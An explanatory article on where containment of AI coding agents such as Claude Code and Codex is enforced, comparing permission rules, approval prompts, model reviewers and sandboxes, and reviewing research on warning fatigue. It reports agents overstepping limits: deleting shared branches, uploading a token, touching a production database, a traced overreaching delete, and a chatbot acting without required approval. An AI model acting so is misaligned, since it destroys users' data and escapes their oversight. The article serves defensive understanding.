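# What developers and operators believe about where AI agent containment is enforced

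## Where can an AI agent's containment be enforced?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, edit files, browse the web or send messages over many steps. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of permission systems for such agents, defines them in nearly the same way, as systems that combine language models with non-AI components to call and run external tools. The model itself only produces text, some of which consists of tool calls. A tool call is a request in a fixed format for one action, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) or a change to a file. The non-AI software around the model, called the harness, receives the request and determines whether and how to run it. The harness then returns the result to the model, which produces the next request. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex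 are coding agents that work this way, and developers often run them on the same laptop that holds their passwords and private files.

Agents sometimes overreach, meaning they go beyond what the user asked for, even if their permissions allow it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from Anthropic's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted changes to a live production database. Anthropic attributes all three to a model that was too eager to finish the job. Attackers can also redirect an agent by planting text in a file or web page, which is called prompt injection.

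Containment is whatever limits what an agent can actually read, change or reach. Several mechanisms provide it, and each has an enforcement point, the component that would stop a forbidden action. The people who oversee agents seldom see these components at work, so they predict what the system will do from a mental model, a working picture of how it behaves. Overtrust is relying on a safeguard more than its protection warrants, for instance by leaving an agent alone with irreplaceable files in the mistaken belief that it is sandboxed. Undertrust is relying on a safeguard less than its protection warrants, for instance by reading and approving every command inside a sealed, disposable machine, where a bad command could do little harm. Habituation is the decline in attention to a signal that a person sees repeatedly, so that a developer reads the fortieth approval dialog of an afternoon less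 carefully than the first.

### The enforcement points, from the prompt outwards

Michael and Roesner sort permission systems by what detects a violation. Some systems have no way to detect one and rely on the agent's best efforts to comply. In others, a second AI model judges compliance, plain code checks it, a person decides in real time, or an outside tool provider applies its own rules. Whether code or a model makes the decision matters a great deal, because code always gives the same answer to the same input, while a model can answer differently on a second try and can be influenced by the text it reads.

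Written instructions are the weakest layer. They may be a sentence in the user's prompt or a line in a project file such as CLAUDE.md, which holds standing guidance for Claude Code. They work only if the model follows them. An instruction to delete nothing outside the project makes a stray deletion less likely, but it doesn't block the deletion if the model requests one anyway. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. An automated reviewer, where one is running, does read the conversation, and Anthropic says it treats "don't push" as grounds for blocking a push. But the harness keeps no separate record of the instruction, so this protection can be lost when the harness condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises anyone who wants a hard guarantee to write a deny rule.

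Permission rules are stored settings that a person writes in advance and the harness's code applies to matching actions. In Claude Code, a rule can allow an action without asking, force a question, or deny the action outright. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, so a broad deny rule on Amazon cloud commands also blocks the one harmless command that a narrower allow rule names. Deny rules stay in force in every permission mode, although on personal machines with no organisation's settings, an extension that the user installed can approve a call that a rule would refuse. A shell rule checks only the text of the command the model wrote, before anything runs, and does not control what the program does afterwards. Anthropic says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, file rules apply to the agent's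 own file tools and the common file commands that the harness recognises, but not to a script that opens files by itself.

At an approval prompt, the harness shows a person the pending action and waits for an answer. A typical Claude Code prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, `npm test`, and up to four choices: yes, yes without asking again for commands of this kind, yes with a switch to automated review, and no. Michael and Roesner count this as deterministic enforcement, which is fair in a narrow sense, since the harness reliably does what the person answered. The person may still give a bad answer. The prompt also covers only the actions that the harness sends to it, and Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking. Once a person has said yes, the prompt doesn't limit what the command does. The "don't ask again" choice also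 applies more widely than many users may expect. For a shell command, Claude Code saves it as an allow rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository.

An automated reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. In Claude Code, this is called auto mode. As Anthropic described it at launch, the reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, tuned towards blocking, and reasons at length only about actions flagged by that first check. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer, and the contents of files and web pages, which could include planted instructions. Reads and ordinary edits inside the project skip the review. In Codex, the reviewer is a separate agent that replaces the user at the edge of the sandbox, so it reviews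 only requests to cross that edge (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In both products, a model judges what the user authorised, and it can be wrong. In Anthropic's own test, the reviewer let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. Anthropic calls the reviewer a per-action control, not an isolation boundary.

An operating-system sandbox restricts a running process. The user or vendor sets the limits beforehand, and the operating system enforces them regardless of intent. Anthropic points out that the limits apply whatever command the model runs, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and every process they start. By default, those commands can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can also read nearly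 the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user blocks this. The agent's built-in file tools run outside this sandbox, as do hooks (scripts that the harness triggers) and local MCP servers (add-on programs that give the agent more tools). A sandbox also doesn't stop the agent from damaging files in the folders it can write to.

A container or virtual machine encloses the whole agent, including its harness, file tools and add-ons. A virtual machine also has its own operating-system kernel, and Anthropic rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation available. The agent can still reach whatever the person setting up the environment makes available inside it. If they connected the project folder with write access, the agent can damage the project, and if they left a password file inside, the agent can read it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*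 warns that when Codex runs in a development container with its own sandbox off, a malicious project can send out anything available in the container, including Codex's login details.

Network limits determine which machines the agent's commands can contact. Claude Code's sandbox relies on a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, that compares each requested hostname with a list of allowed domains, which is empty at first. Code does the comparison, but a person or the automated reviewer may decide whether to allow a host that isn't on the list. In bypass mode, the proxy lets unlisted hosts through unless the user has locked the list. By default, the proxy checks where a connection goes without decrypting its contents, so data could still leave through an allowed site. Codex keeps the network off for local commands unless the user turns it on. Its cloud version can go online to install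 software during a setup phase, but the agent phase that follows is offline by default.

Remote services are the last place where containment can be enforced, through credentials and the services' own checks. A code-hosting site can refuse a change to a protected branch even if the harness on the laptop allowed it, because the site's own code and the account's rights determine what is accepted. Vendors also try to keep strong credentials away from the agent. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy holds the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and issues narrower credentials inside it. Anthropic says the proxy also checks branch names and repository destinations before a git operation goes through. Codex's cloud version removes stored secrets before the agent phase begins. These measures don't stop actions that the credential permits. If a developer signs an agent in with an administrator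 account, the agent can do whatever that account can, and the remote service cannot detect which actions the developer would have objected to.

### What the agent can touch, and when it must ask

UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* reduce containment to what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Sandboxes, containers, network limits and credentials determine what it can touch, while prompts and reviewers handle when it must ask. Permission rules do some of both, since a deny rule blocks a tool call and an ask rule only delays it.

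Codex has separate settings for the sandbox boundary (`sandbox_mode`) and for when it stops to ask permission (`approval_policy`). In `read-only` mode, the agent can read files but not change them. In `workspace-write` mode, it can also edit files and run commands inside the project and temporary folders. The `danger-full-access` mode removes the file and network limits. Under the `on-request` approval policy, Codex asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and under `never` it doesn't ask at all. OpenAI recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` for folders under version control, where earlier copies of the files are recoverable, and `read-only` for other folders.

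Codex has separate settings for sandboxing and approvals, which OpenAI's *Sandbox* calls "different controls that work together". When approvals are set to `never`, Codex shows no prompts in either the `read-only` or the `danger-full-access` sandbox mode, but it can change nothing in the first and can delete the user's home folder in the second. A user therefore can't tell from the lack of prompts which sandbox mode is on.

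Another Codex setting determines whether the user or the automated reviewer answers the requests. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, stresses that changing the reviewer does not widen the sandbox. It lists three modes for the ChatGPT desktop app: asking for approval, automatic review, and full access. The first two share the same workspace boundary.

These settings change often, so what people know about them can quickly go out of date. Until August 2026 Codex had another approval policy, `untrusted`, which the Texas slides still list. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), `untrusted` required approval before every command that changed anything, even where the sandbox already confined the command. Its replacement, `on-request`, allows most edits inside the project without approval. Developers who relied on `untrusted` as a checkpoint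 for ordinary edits now have to write rules to get that checkpoint back. The change is hard to miss because Codex refuses to start with the old value, and Blake Crosley's *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026) reproduced the error.

Other changes are easier to overlook. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, in which users write named profiles of file and network limits. These profiles do not combine with the older sandbox settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains an old `sandbox_mode` line, Codex generally uses that setting instead of the user's chosen profile. Someone could therefore write a careful profile, see no prompt that contradicts it, and be working under different limits.

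Claude Code divides things differently. Its permission modes deal mostly with asking:

| Mode | What happens when the agent requests an action |
|---|---|
| Manual | The harness asks before most edits, shell commands and network use |
| Accept edits | File edits and common file commands inside the project go ahead, and most other actions still ask |
| Plan | The agent explores and proposes, and edits wait until the user approves the plan |
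| Auto | The reviewing model decides on most actions that would otherwise prompt |
| Don't ask | The harness refuses anything that would otherwise prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything runs at once, without prompt or review |

The sandbox is a separate setting, off by default, that a user can combine with any of these modes. When it is on, a further option called auto-allow lets commands that stay inside the sandbox run without a prompt, even in Manual mode. Auto-allow skips the prompt because the operating system enforces the sandbox's boundary, whereas the similarly named auto mode skips it based on a model's assessment of the command.

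The default starting mode has also changed. Anthropic's announcement of auto mode, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described Claude Code as asking for approval by default before every file write and shell command. According to the documentation as of November 2026, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode by default on every plan, from version 2.1.283 onwards. Sessions that start from a script without an interactive window begin in Manual mode instead. Because nobody is there to answer, Claude Code denies calls that need approval unless the user has set up a rule or program to approve them.

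Codex and Claude Code have nearly opposite defaults. Codex uses the operating system to confine commands and asks a person to approve requests to cross that boundary. Claude Code runs commands without operating system confinement and has a model review the risky ones. A developer who understands one tool correctly can therefore be badly wrong about how the other is contained.

### One delete command, traced through the layers

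Suppose a developer keeps a website in a folder called `site`, next to a folder called `old-assets` that holds the only copy of some photographs. The developer tells an agent to tidy up the project. The agent finds a `build` folder full of temporary files in `site`, decides that `old-assets` is left over too, and requests `rm -rf build ../old-assets`, which would delete both folders and their contents without asking for confirmation. The developer wanted `build` deleted, but deleting `old-assets` is overreach.

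The table shows what happens to the request in Claude Code under three common settings. "Prompts only" means Manual mode with the sandbox off. "Sandbox on" means Manual mode with the sandbox running and auto-allow selected. "Bypass mode" means no prompts, no review and no sandbox.

| Layer | Prompts only | Sandbox on | Bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | May keep the model from asking | May keep the model from asking | May keep the model from asking |
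| Permission rule | Stops the command if a deny rule matches it | Same | Same |
| Approval prompt | Stops the command if the person says no | Appears only if the agent retries outside the sandbox | Absent |
| Automated reviewer | Off | Off | Off |
| Operating-system sandbox | Off | Refuses to delete `old-assets` | Off |
| Container or virtual machine | Protects `old-assets` only if someone set one up and left that folder out | Same | Same |
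| Network limits | No bearing on a local file | Same | Same |
| Credentials and remote checks | No bearing on a local file | Same | Same |

With only permission prompts and no deny rule, the developer is the only one who can stop a dangerous command. The dialog shows the whole command, but the dangerous part comes in the second half of the line, after exactly what the developer asked for. A developer who reads it carefully will refuse, but one in a hurry will recognise `build` and press yes, and nothing else protects the photographs.

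With the sandbox on, the command starts without a prompt. The operating system lets it delete `build`, which is in the writable project folder, but blocks it from deleting `old-assets`, so the photographs survive even if nobody is watching. The agent then gets an error, and by default it may ask to run the command again outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, the developer sees a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)" and faces the same decision as before, but the label gives a better reason to stop and read. An allow rule that matches the command would approve the retry without a prompt. Users can turn off the retry with a setting that Anthropic calls strict sandbox mode. Codex behaves much the same way in its default configuration. Its sandbox blocks the action, and the agent has to ask before it can go further.

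In bypass mode, with no deny rule and no container, Claude Code deletes the photographs. Turning on the sandbox might not prevent this, because Claude Code retries the blocked command outside the sandbox without asking unless the user has also selected strict mode. Anthropic tells users to run bypass sessions only inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar enclosure around the whole program. If the developer had used a container and shared only `site` with it, `old-assets` would not have been there to delete.

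A new Claude Code user gets none of these three. Under auto mode, the command would go to the reviewing model, whose default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. The request to tidy up named neither folder. In a similar example published by Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent moved to delete branches on the remote server. Anthropic says auto mode would block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. Auto mode would therefore probably block the deletion of the photographs too, but that depends on the model's judgement, while the sandbox's refusal does not.

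Claude Code also checks whether an `rm` or `rmdir` command targets the home folder, the root of the disk, the working folder or a few similar places, and treats such a command as a critical-path removal. No allow rule can approve the command once the harness recognises it, and bypass mode by default still prompts or refuses. In a terminal, if the user doesn't answer the bypass-mode prompt within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command. This check would have applied if the command had named the developer's entire home folder, but it doesn't cover `old-assets`, which is neither the working folder nor one of its parents. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands and does not replace an operating-system control. Since version 2.1.311, users can also switch off the bypass-mode prompt.

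### Three misconceptions

The lecturer opens the Texas slides with three beliefs about agent permissions and asks students which one they would defend. All three are wrong, at least as general statements. The lecturer chose them as teaching examples and doesn't say how many people hold them.

It is a mistake to believe that a deny rule against recursive deletion means the agent can never delete the user's files. The rule only stops commands whose text matches it, and doesn't cover a deletion that reaches the harness in another form. Deny rules are still useful, and the lecturer's own configuration shows a sensible way to rely on them. It allows every shell command without asking and has about twenty deny rules, which the slides label as guardrails against accidents. For real protection, the lecturer commits everything important and pushes it to a remote server beforehand, then reads through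 the agent's changes afterwards. The slides tell beginners not to copy this setup.

Another belief is that approval prompts are the safety mechanism, so an agent that asks more often is safer. In the deletion example, the prompt protected the photographs only if the developer read to the end of the line. Each added prompt about something harmless makes the developer a little less likely to do that, and OpenAI gives relief from approval fatigue as a reason for having a sandbox. The slides call a prompt that people click without reading "configuration debt" and recommend fixing the rule that produced it. I would not say that prompts are worthless, and the vendors don't say so either.

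 Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully reviews every action by hand, a move to auto mode is arguably a step backwards.

The remaining belief is that the sandbox is on by default, so a newly installed agent is already confined to its project. This is roughly true of what Codex can change in its default mode. It is false for Claude Code, but a developer who moves there from Codex may still assume it is true. Even when a user has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, it may not run, because it doesn't support native Windows and needs extra packages on Linux. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands unconfined unless the user has set it to exit instead. According to Daniel Vaughan, Codex's sandbox had a related fault on Linux and Windows until version 0.150.0, which began blocking paths that the sandbox could not evaluate instead of allowing access to them.

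A direct test can show whether containment is enforced on a given machine. The Texas homework has students ask Codex to write a file outside its allowed folders, deny the permission prompt, and confirm that no file appeared. Anthropic suggests a similar test for Claude Code, in which the user asks the agent to create an empty file in the home folder. The agent has to run the command, because commands that the user types at Claude Code's shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox and would succeed whether or not the sandbox works.

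## What did research on earlier security prompts find?

Phones, browsers and operating systems interrupted people with security questions long before coding agents did, and researchers measured how people responded. Agent researchers now build on those findings. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, an interview and survey study of software practitioners, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude from them that a permission prompt doesn't ensure that anyone understands the request or thinks about its consequences. That is a fair reading, but the older results are more positive than people often assume, and some warnings worked very well.

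### Android permissions

In 2011, Android phones displayed a list of permissions before installing an app. Each permission covered a resource or an ability, such as reading the contact list, and the operating system enforced it, so an app without permission to send text messages could not send any. Users could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. It was unclear whether they understood what they were accepting.

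Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop. These 25 thought the interview was about how people choose apps, because the researchers didn't want talk of security to make them more careful than usual. In the researchers' model, a person has to notice a warning, understand it and then act on it, and a failure at one step makes the later steps irrelevant.

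Few people looked at an app's list of permissions when installing it. Of the 25 interviewees, the researchers could classify 24: four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. Three of the ten interviewees who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to read it and had stopped. About 90% of apps came with such a list, so they had many chances to get used to skipping it.

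Each survey respondent also answered three multiple-choice questions about what a given permission allowed. Only 8 of 302 got all three right, and the average score was 21%. The scores were low partly because an answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one. Another 32% of answers were partly right, meaning the person roughly understood the permission but thought it covered more or less than it did. The layout added to the confusion. The permission to place phone calls appeared under a large heading, "Services that cost you money", and 27 respondents thought it let the app charge their credit card, nearly as many as the 30 who knew it was about calls.

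In an interview question closely related to agent containment, researchers asked each participant to choose an app they had recently used on their own phone and say whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Four participants had chosen an app that could do this, and three of them said it couldn't. One of the three seemed to think that every app needs the user's approval before it sends a text, whatever its permissions, but no such approval prompt existed.

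Of the 21 people whose apps could not send texts, eleven thought the apps could, and several of them reasoned that internet access or the phone permission must include texting. One of the eleven had some experience as an Android developer but didn't know whether texting had its own permission. Felt and colleagues point out that this is hard for anybody, because to be sure that an app can't do something, a person has to know about the permissions it never requested, and Android had 134 permissions in total.

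Refusing to install an app didn't reliably show that people understood permissions either. In the survey, 57% said they had once decided against an app because of its permissions, but only five of the 25 interviewees could give details of such a case. Two of those five did very badly when the researchers asked them to explain permissions. Five of the 25 interviewees did understand most of the permissions they saw and had looked at the list at least occasionally. Felt and colleagues thought such a minority might protect everyone else by writing reviews of suspicious apps.

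### Browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used far more data. It covers 25,405,944 security warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome between late April and early July 2013 to people who shared usage data with the browser makers. Malware warnings are for sites that spread harmful software, and phishing warnings are for sites that trick visitors into giving away passwords. SSL warnings appear when the browser cannot confirm a site's identity, which may be due to an attack or just a badly configured server. The table gives the click-through rate, which is the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue to the site.

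| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at five of the six warnings, a much better result than security researchers had expected. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) still write, in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, that browser users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them. Neither SSL rate in the field data is that high. A 2009 laboratory study by Sunshine and colleagues, which Akhawe and Felt review, did find rates of 90% or more for Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7. But when other researchers repeated that experiment, more than 40% of their participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

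Chrome users still clicked through SSL warnings at more than double the rate of Firefox users, and Akhawe and Felt considered five explanations for the gap. They doubted that the number of clicks mattered much. Firefox users needed three clicks to get past the warning and Chrome users only one, but 84% of those who made the first two clicks in Firefox also made the third. Akhawe and Felt thought differences between the two groups of users could explain only a few percentage points of the gap. The appearance of the warnings probably contributed, since Firefox's had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title.

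The other two explanations concern which warnings were counted. On some important sites, such as PayPal, Chrome didn't let users past an SSL warning, so Akhawe and Felt left those warnings out. If people would have obeyed every one of them, leaving them out accounts for up to 15 of the 37 points. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the same warning again on every visit. Someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times would click through nine warnings out of ten in Chrome, but one out of two in Firefox. Akhawe and Felt had no data on repeat visits, so nobody knows how much of the gap this explains. This is a good reason to be careful when comparing approval rates between two products that store "don't ask again" answers differently.

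To isolate the effect of design, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment, *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), in which they showed randomly selected Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning. People clicked through 67.9% of Chrome's own warnings and 56.1% of the copies. The experiment left out Firefox's final confirmation box. After adding an estimate for that box, the researchers attributed between 12 and 20 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers to design. They suspected the text, the layout or the choice of default button, because nothing else they tried made much difference. Drawings of a policeman or a criminal staring at the user had almost no effect. An extra click also did very little, since 98% of those who took the first step past the warning also took the second.

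The larger study also found signs of fatigue. Nearly half of the people who clicked through an SSL warning in Chrome did so within 1.5 seconds. The most common type of SSL error had the highest click-through rate, 82%, and the fastest clicks. Expired certificates, the least common of the three main types, had a rate of 57%. Akhawe and Felt acknowledge that repetition may not explain the whole difference, because an expired certificate usually appears on a site that worked before and so comes as a surprise. Users opened the longer explanation in only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings.

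### Wrong ideas about the danger

People may read a warning carefully and still choose badly because they misunderstand what it is about. Rick Wash interviewed American home users about computer security and found that they relied on "folk models", informal theories of who attacks computers and why. He identified four models of viruses and four of hackers. Kauer, Günther and colleagues (2012) repeated the study in Germany in *A Comparison of American and German Folk Models of Home Computer Security* and found eleven models, eight similar to Wash's. People use these models to decide which precautions are worth the trouble. Someone who thinks hackers target only the rich, for example, has little reason to worry about a warning on a home laptop.

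In *Too Much Knowledge?*, Wash and Rader (2015) are sceptical that people just need more information. Many of the American internet users they surveyed held only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and those people were the least likely to say they took protective measures. The content of people's beliefs also mattered, and Wash and Rader advise against giving everyone the same message.

Akhawe and Felt summarise a set of interviews in which users with advanced knowledge said they would not continue past an SSL warning on a bank's website, while novices said they would. The novices' choice would make sense if the site were definitely the bank's, since banks have strong security, but the warning means that it might not be. Some novices also think that saving a suspicious attachment is riskier than opening it, because they believe that opening only shows a preview while saving puts the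 file on the computer. Saving is safer because a virus scanner can check the file before anyone opens it.

The closest precedent for an agent's approval prompt is probably User Account Control, which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista. When a program needs administrator rights, Windows pauses and shows the user a prompt. A click is normally enough to approve it on an administrator account, but a user with fewer rights must enter an administrator's password. Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) observed and interviewed 45 Windows users, all of whom worked in an administrator account. Sixty-nine per cent did not apply the User Account Control approach correctly, and 91% were unaware of the benefits of a low-privilege account or the risks of a high-privilege one. Most of what the participants knew about low-privilege accounts was that they restricted the user.

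Claude Code's and Codex's settings can also lead users to confuse asking for permission with containing a program. A low-privilege account limits what any program can do, even if the user answers prompts carelessly. The participants had given up most of that protection and were left with a prompt that many of them handled wrongly. An agent user who turns off a sandbox because it keeps blocking things, and trusts the approval prompts instead, gives up protection in much the same way.

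### Habituation

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues looked for habituation to warnings using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time participants saw a warning and fell further with each later exposure. Habituation therefore begins well before people have had time to tire of a warning, so telling them to concentrate harder is unlikely to help much.

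The researchers also designed a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time it is shown. With repetition, it lost much less of its effect than an ordinary warning did, both in the brain scans and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse cursor movements.

The same group then ran a longer experiment. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) followed participants for five days with fMRI and eye tracking. The pattern of habituation lasted all week, and the changing warnings kept their advantage throughout. Attention partly recovered from one day to the next when the researchers withheld the warnings, but not enough to offset the overall decline, according to a passage from the researchers quoted in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018). The researchers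 also report that four variations of a warning were enough to sustain attention.

A person may look at a warning and still ignore it, so *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) added a three-week field experiment that measured whether people obeyed permission warnings. Obedience fell substantially over the three weeks with standard warnings, but it fell much more slowly with changing ones and was still high at the end. This is the best evidence that variety affects decisions as well as eye movements. Variety can't help a person who looks at the warning and misunderstands it, like most of the Android users in the coffee shop.

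### When is it right to click through?

Nearly every click past a malware or phishing warning is a failure, since the list of dangerous sites behind these warnings contains very few mistakes. Clicking past an SSL warning may be sensible, though. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which a fifth of the thousand most popular SSL sites triggered a false warning because their servers were set up badly. The 23% of malware warnings that Chrome users dismissed could therefore be more worrying than the 70% of SSL warnings they dismissed.

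In their account of permission prompts, Salerno and colleagues refer to two kinds of error described in research on automation. Parasuraman and Riley define misuse as relying on automation more than one should, and disuse as neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See add that trust should match what the automation can do, and that overtrust leads to misuse and undertrust to disuse. A user who ignores a real SSL warning after seeing twenty false ones has fallen into disuse, but this is fairly understandable because the user has learned from those warnings to expect false alarms.

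Approval prompts complicate this picture, because the safeguard consists largely of the person. To overtrust a prompt is to overtrust one's own attention.

### How much of this applies to agents?

A browser shows a malware warning because a site is on a list of dangerous sites. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a prompt usually appears because the agent has requested an edit or a command, whether or not it looks suspicious. In this respect it resembles Android's permission list. People were most likely to obey warnings that were almost always right, and most of what a coding agent requests in a day is presumably harmless. A developer who approves nearly everything may well be right nearly every time, so a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. But a developer with this habit will also approve the rare bad command. Codex's default prompts should be somewhat more informative, since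 they appear when the agent needs to go beyond its sandbox.

Like browser security warnings, an agent's requests for approval interrupt people in the middle of a task. Whether they want to reach a page or finish a feature, the quickest way to continue is to say yes. Wang and colleagues describe developers who have to switch repeatedly between their own work and the agent's requests.

The older studies probably understate the problem because developers using AI agents can see many more prompts. In Akhawe and Felt's data, copies of Chrome that showed any SSL warnings showed an average of fewer than four in about five weeks. According to Wang and colleagues, a single coding task, such as reworking the part of a program that handles logins, can trigger dozens of approval prompts in Claude Code, though this is an illustration and not a measurement. Developers who use a sandbox with auto-allow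 or an automated reviewer will see far fewer. Even so, if the brain's response drops at the second exposure and a night's rest restores only part of it, a developer in Manual mode could be well habituated within a morning.

It is less clear whether changing the appearance of agent prompts would help. Each prompt already shows a different command, but in the same box above the same buttons. The experiments tested changes in how a warning looks, which is a separate question from whether new text in a familiar frame keeps people's attention. The answer to that second question affects whether people would notice the dangerous folder in the earlier deletion example, where it came second on the line.

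Agent prompts are also harder to judge. Android had a long but fixed list of permissions, each with the same meaning in every app, whereas a coding agent composes its commands as it works. Salerno and colleagues write that developers have to assess both what an operation would do and whether it fits the task they delegated. The exact command on the screen is more precise than a heading like "Services that cost you money", but it can still leave out much of what will happen. For example, `npm test` runs whatever test script the project contains, and the agent may have just edited that script. Android users could also rely on reviews by people who had already examined the same app, but an agent's command may be one that nobody has seen before.

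Many of the people who supervise coding agents are experts, which is the most hopeful difference from the users in earlier studies. They can read a shell command, which few of the phone users in 2011 could have done, and the interviews about bank warnings suggest that knowledge leads to better choices. But Firefox users on Linux, a system popular with technical people, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Users of Chrome's daily test version, which is meant for advanced users, clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version.

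Akhawe and Felt didn't check whether these users were more skilled, and the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. For example, Chrome users on Linux dismissed fewer malware warnings than those on Windows. Still, the researchers suggest that technically advanced people may feel more confident in their computers' security or find warnings patronising. Developers will probably understand an agent's requests better than phone users understood permissions, but they may not be more cautious about approving them.

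## Do agent products show users where enforcement happens?

Even a developer who can read every shell command needs to know what would stop a harmful one. Vendors explain this in long technical documentation, but in daily use people mostly see menus, mode labels and dialogs. A careful user could work out from these where enforcement happens in some products but not in others. In June 2026, Codex had a labelled switch for its automated reviewer, which was off by default. The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval" under which some actions ran without prompting the user. Michael and Roesner observed both by trying the products for their survey of agent permission systems.

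### Twenty-one designs from research

The survey covers permissions that individual users can set, not rules that a company applies to all its customers. For example, a company might let an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule would get in the way of someone who books through a specialist travel service, and it would be too loose for someone who never wants the details shared.

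Between April and early June 2026, the two researchers started from influential papers and existing surveys, followed the citations, and collected 30 candidates. They dropped nine that dealt only with standalone language models, gave users no policies of their own, or described no concrete system. The remaining 21 were eight peer-reviewed publications, twelve preprints and one open-source program without a paper. Michael did most of the labelling, with periodic feedback from Roesner, so the categories depend largely on one person's judgement.

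Michael and Roesner describe each system at three stages:

- **Specification** is how a person states a policy and how the system stores it. Some systems take no input at all. Others accept plain sentences, labels such as "public" and "private", fixed choices like a phone's "always", "once" and "never", or structured rules. One lets users write a policy as a program.
- **Derivation** is how the system gets from the person's input to the policy it applies. It may use the input exactly, translate it with ordinary code, or have a model translate it. Some systems have a model predict the policy from the task, without the person stating one.
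- **Enforcement** is how the system detects a violation while the agent runs.

An error at one stage can persist even if the next stage works perfectly. Suppose a user types "never contact anyone outside the company", and a model turns this into a rule that covers email but not calendar invitations. Even if code enforces the rule correctly, the user, who sees only the original sentence, expects more protection than the rule provides.

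Twelve of the 21 systems try to spare users from writing detailed policies. Eleven express policies in a mathematically precise form, and twelve enforce them deterministically, either with code or by asking the user. No system does all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two more learn from the user's allow and deny decisions but provide no way to undo what they learn. Only GAAP treats the company that supplies the agent as a possible adversary, so this research does little to help a user misled by a setting in the product itself.

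### Five commercial agents

From late May to early June 2026, the researchers did walkthroughs of five commercial agents. They set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account, looked through its menus, and granted it a few permissions, such as access to a local folder or to a Gmail account made for the experiment. They then gave the agent tasks that needed those permissions and repeated the tasks under each available setting. Finally, they revoked the access and checked whether the agent had lost it.

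| Agent | What the user could set | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", some actions went ahead without a question |
| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder, when the agent asked for it | The session kept the access, and the app had no way to withdraw it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action | ChatGPT asked every time, and users could not approve in advance |
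| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | The agent acted freely in a remote browser |
| Codex | Questions to the user, or automated review | The reviewer was off by default, and once on it covered every tool in the session |

The researchers set the Claude chatbot's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval" and asked for a draft. Claude created it without asking for approval. The browser's console showed that the tool call was tagged `approvalRequired: false`. When they asked Claude why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

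Michael and Roesner conclude that a model had reviewed the action in the user's place without notifying anyone. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the prompt was missing. The tag shows that the software did not require approval, but it does not show which component decided that, and a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence about the code around it. The consequences were mild, because the user had requested the draft and creating it sent nothing. Still, a user who wanted Claude to ask every time had no setting for that and could only always allow the action or block it.

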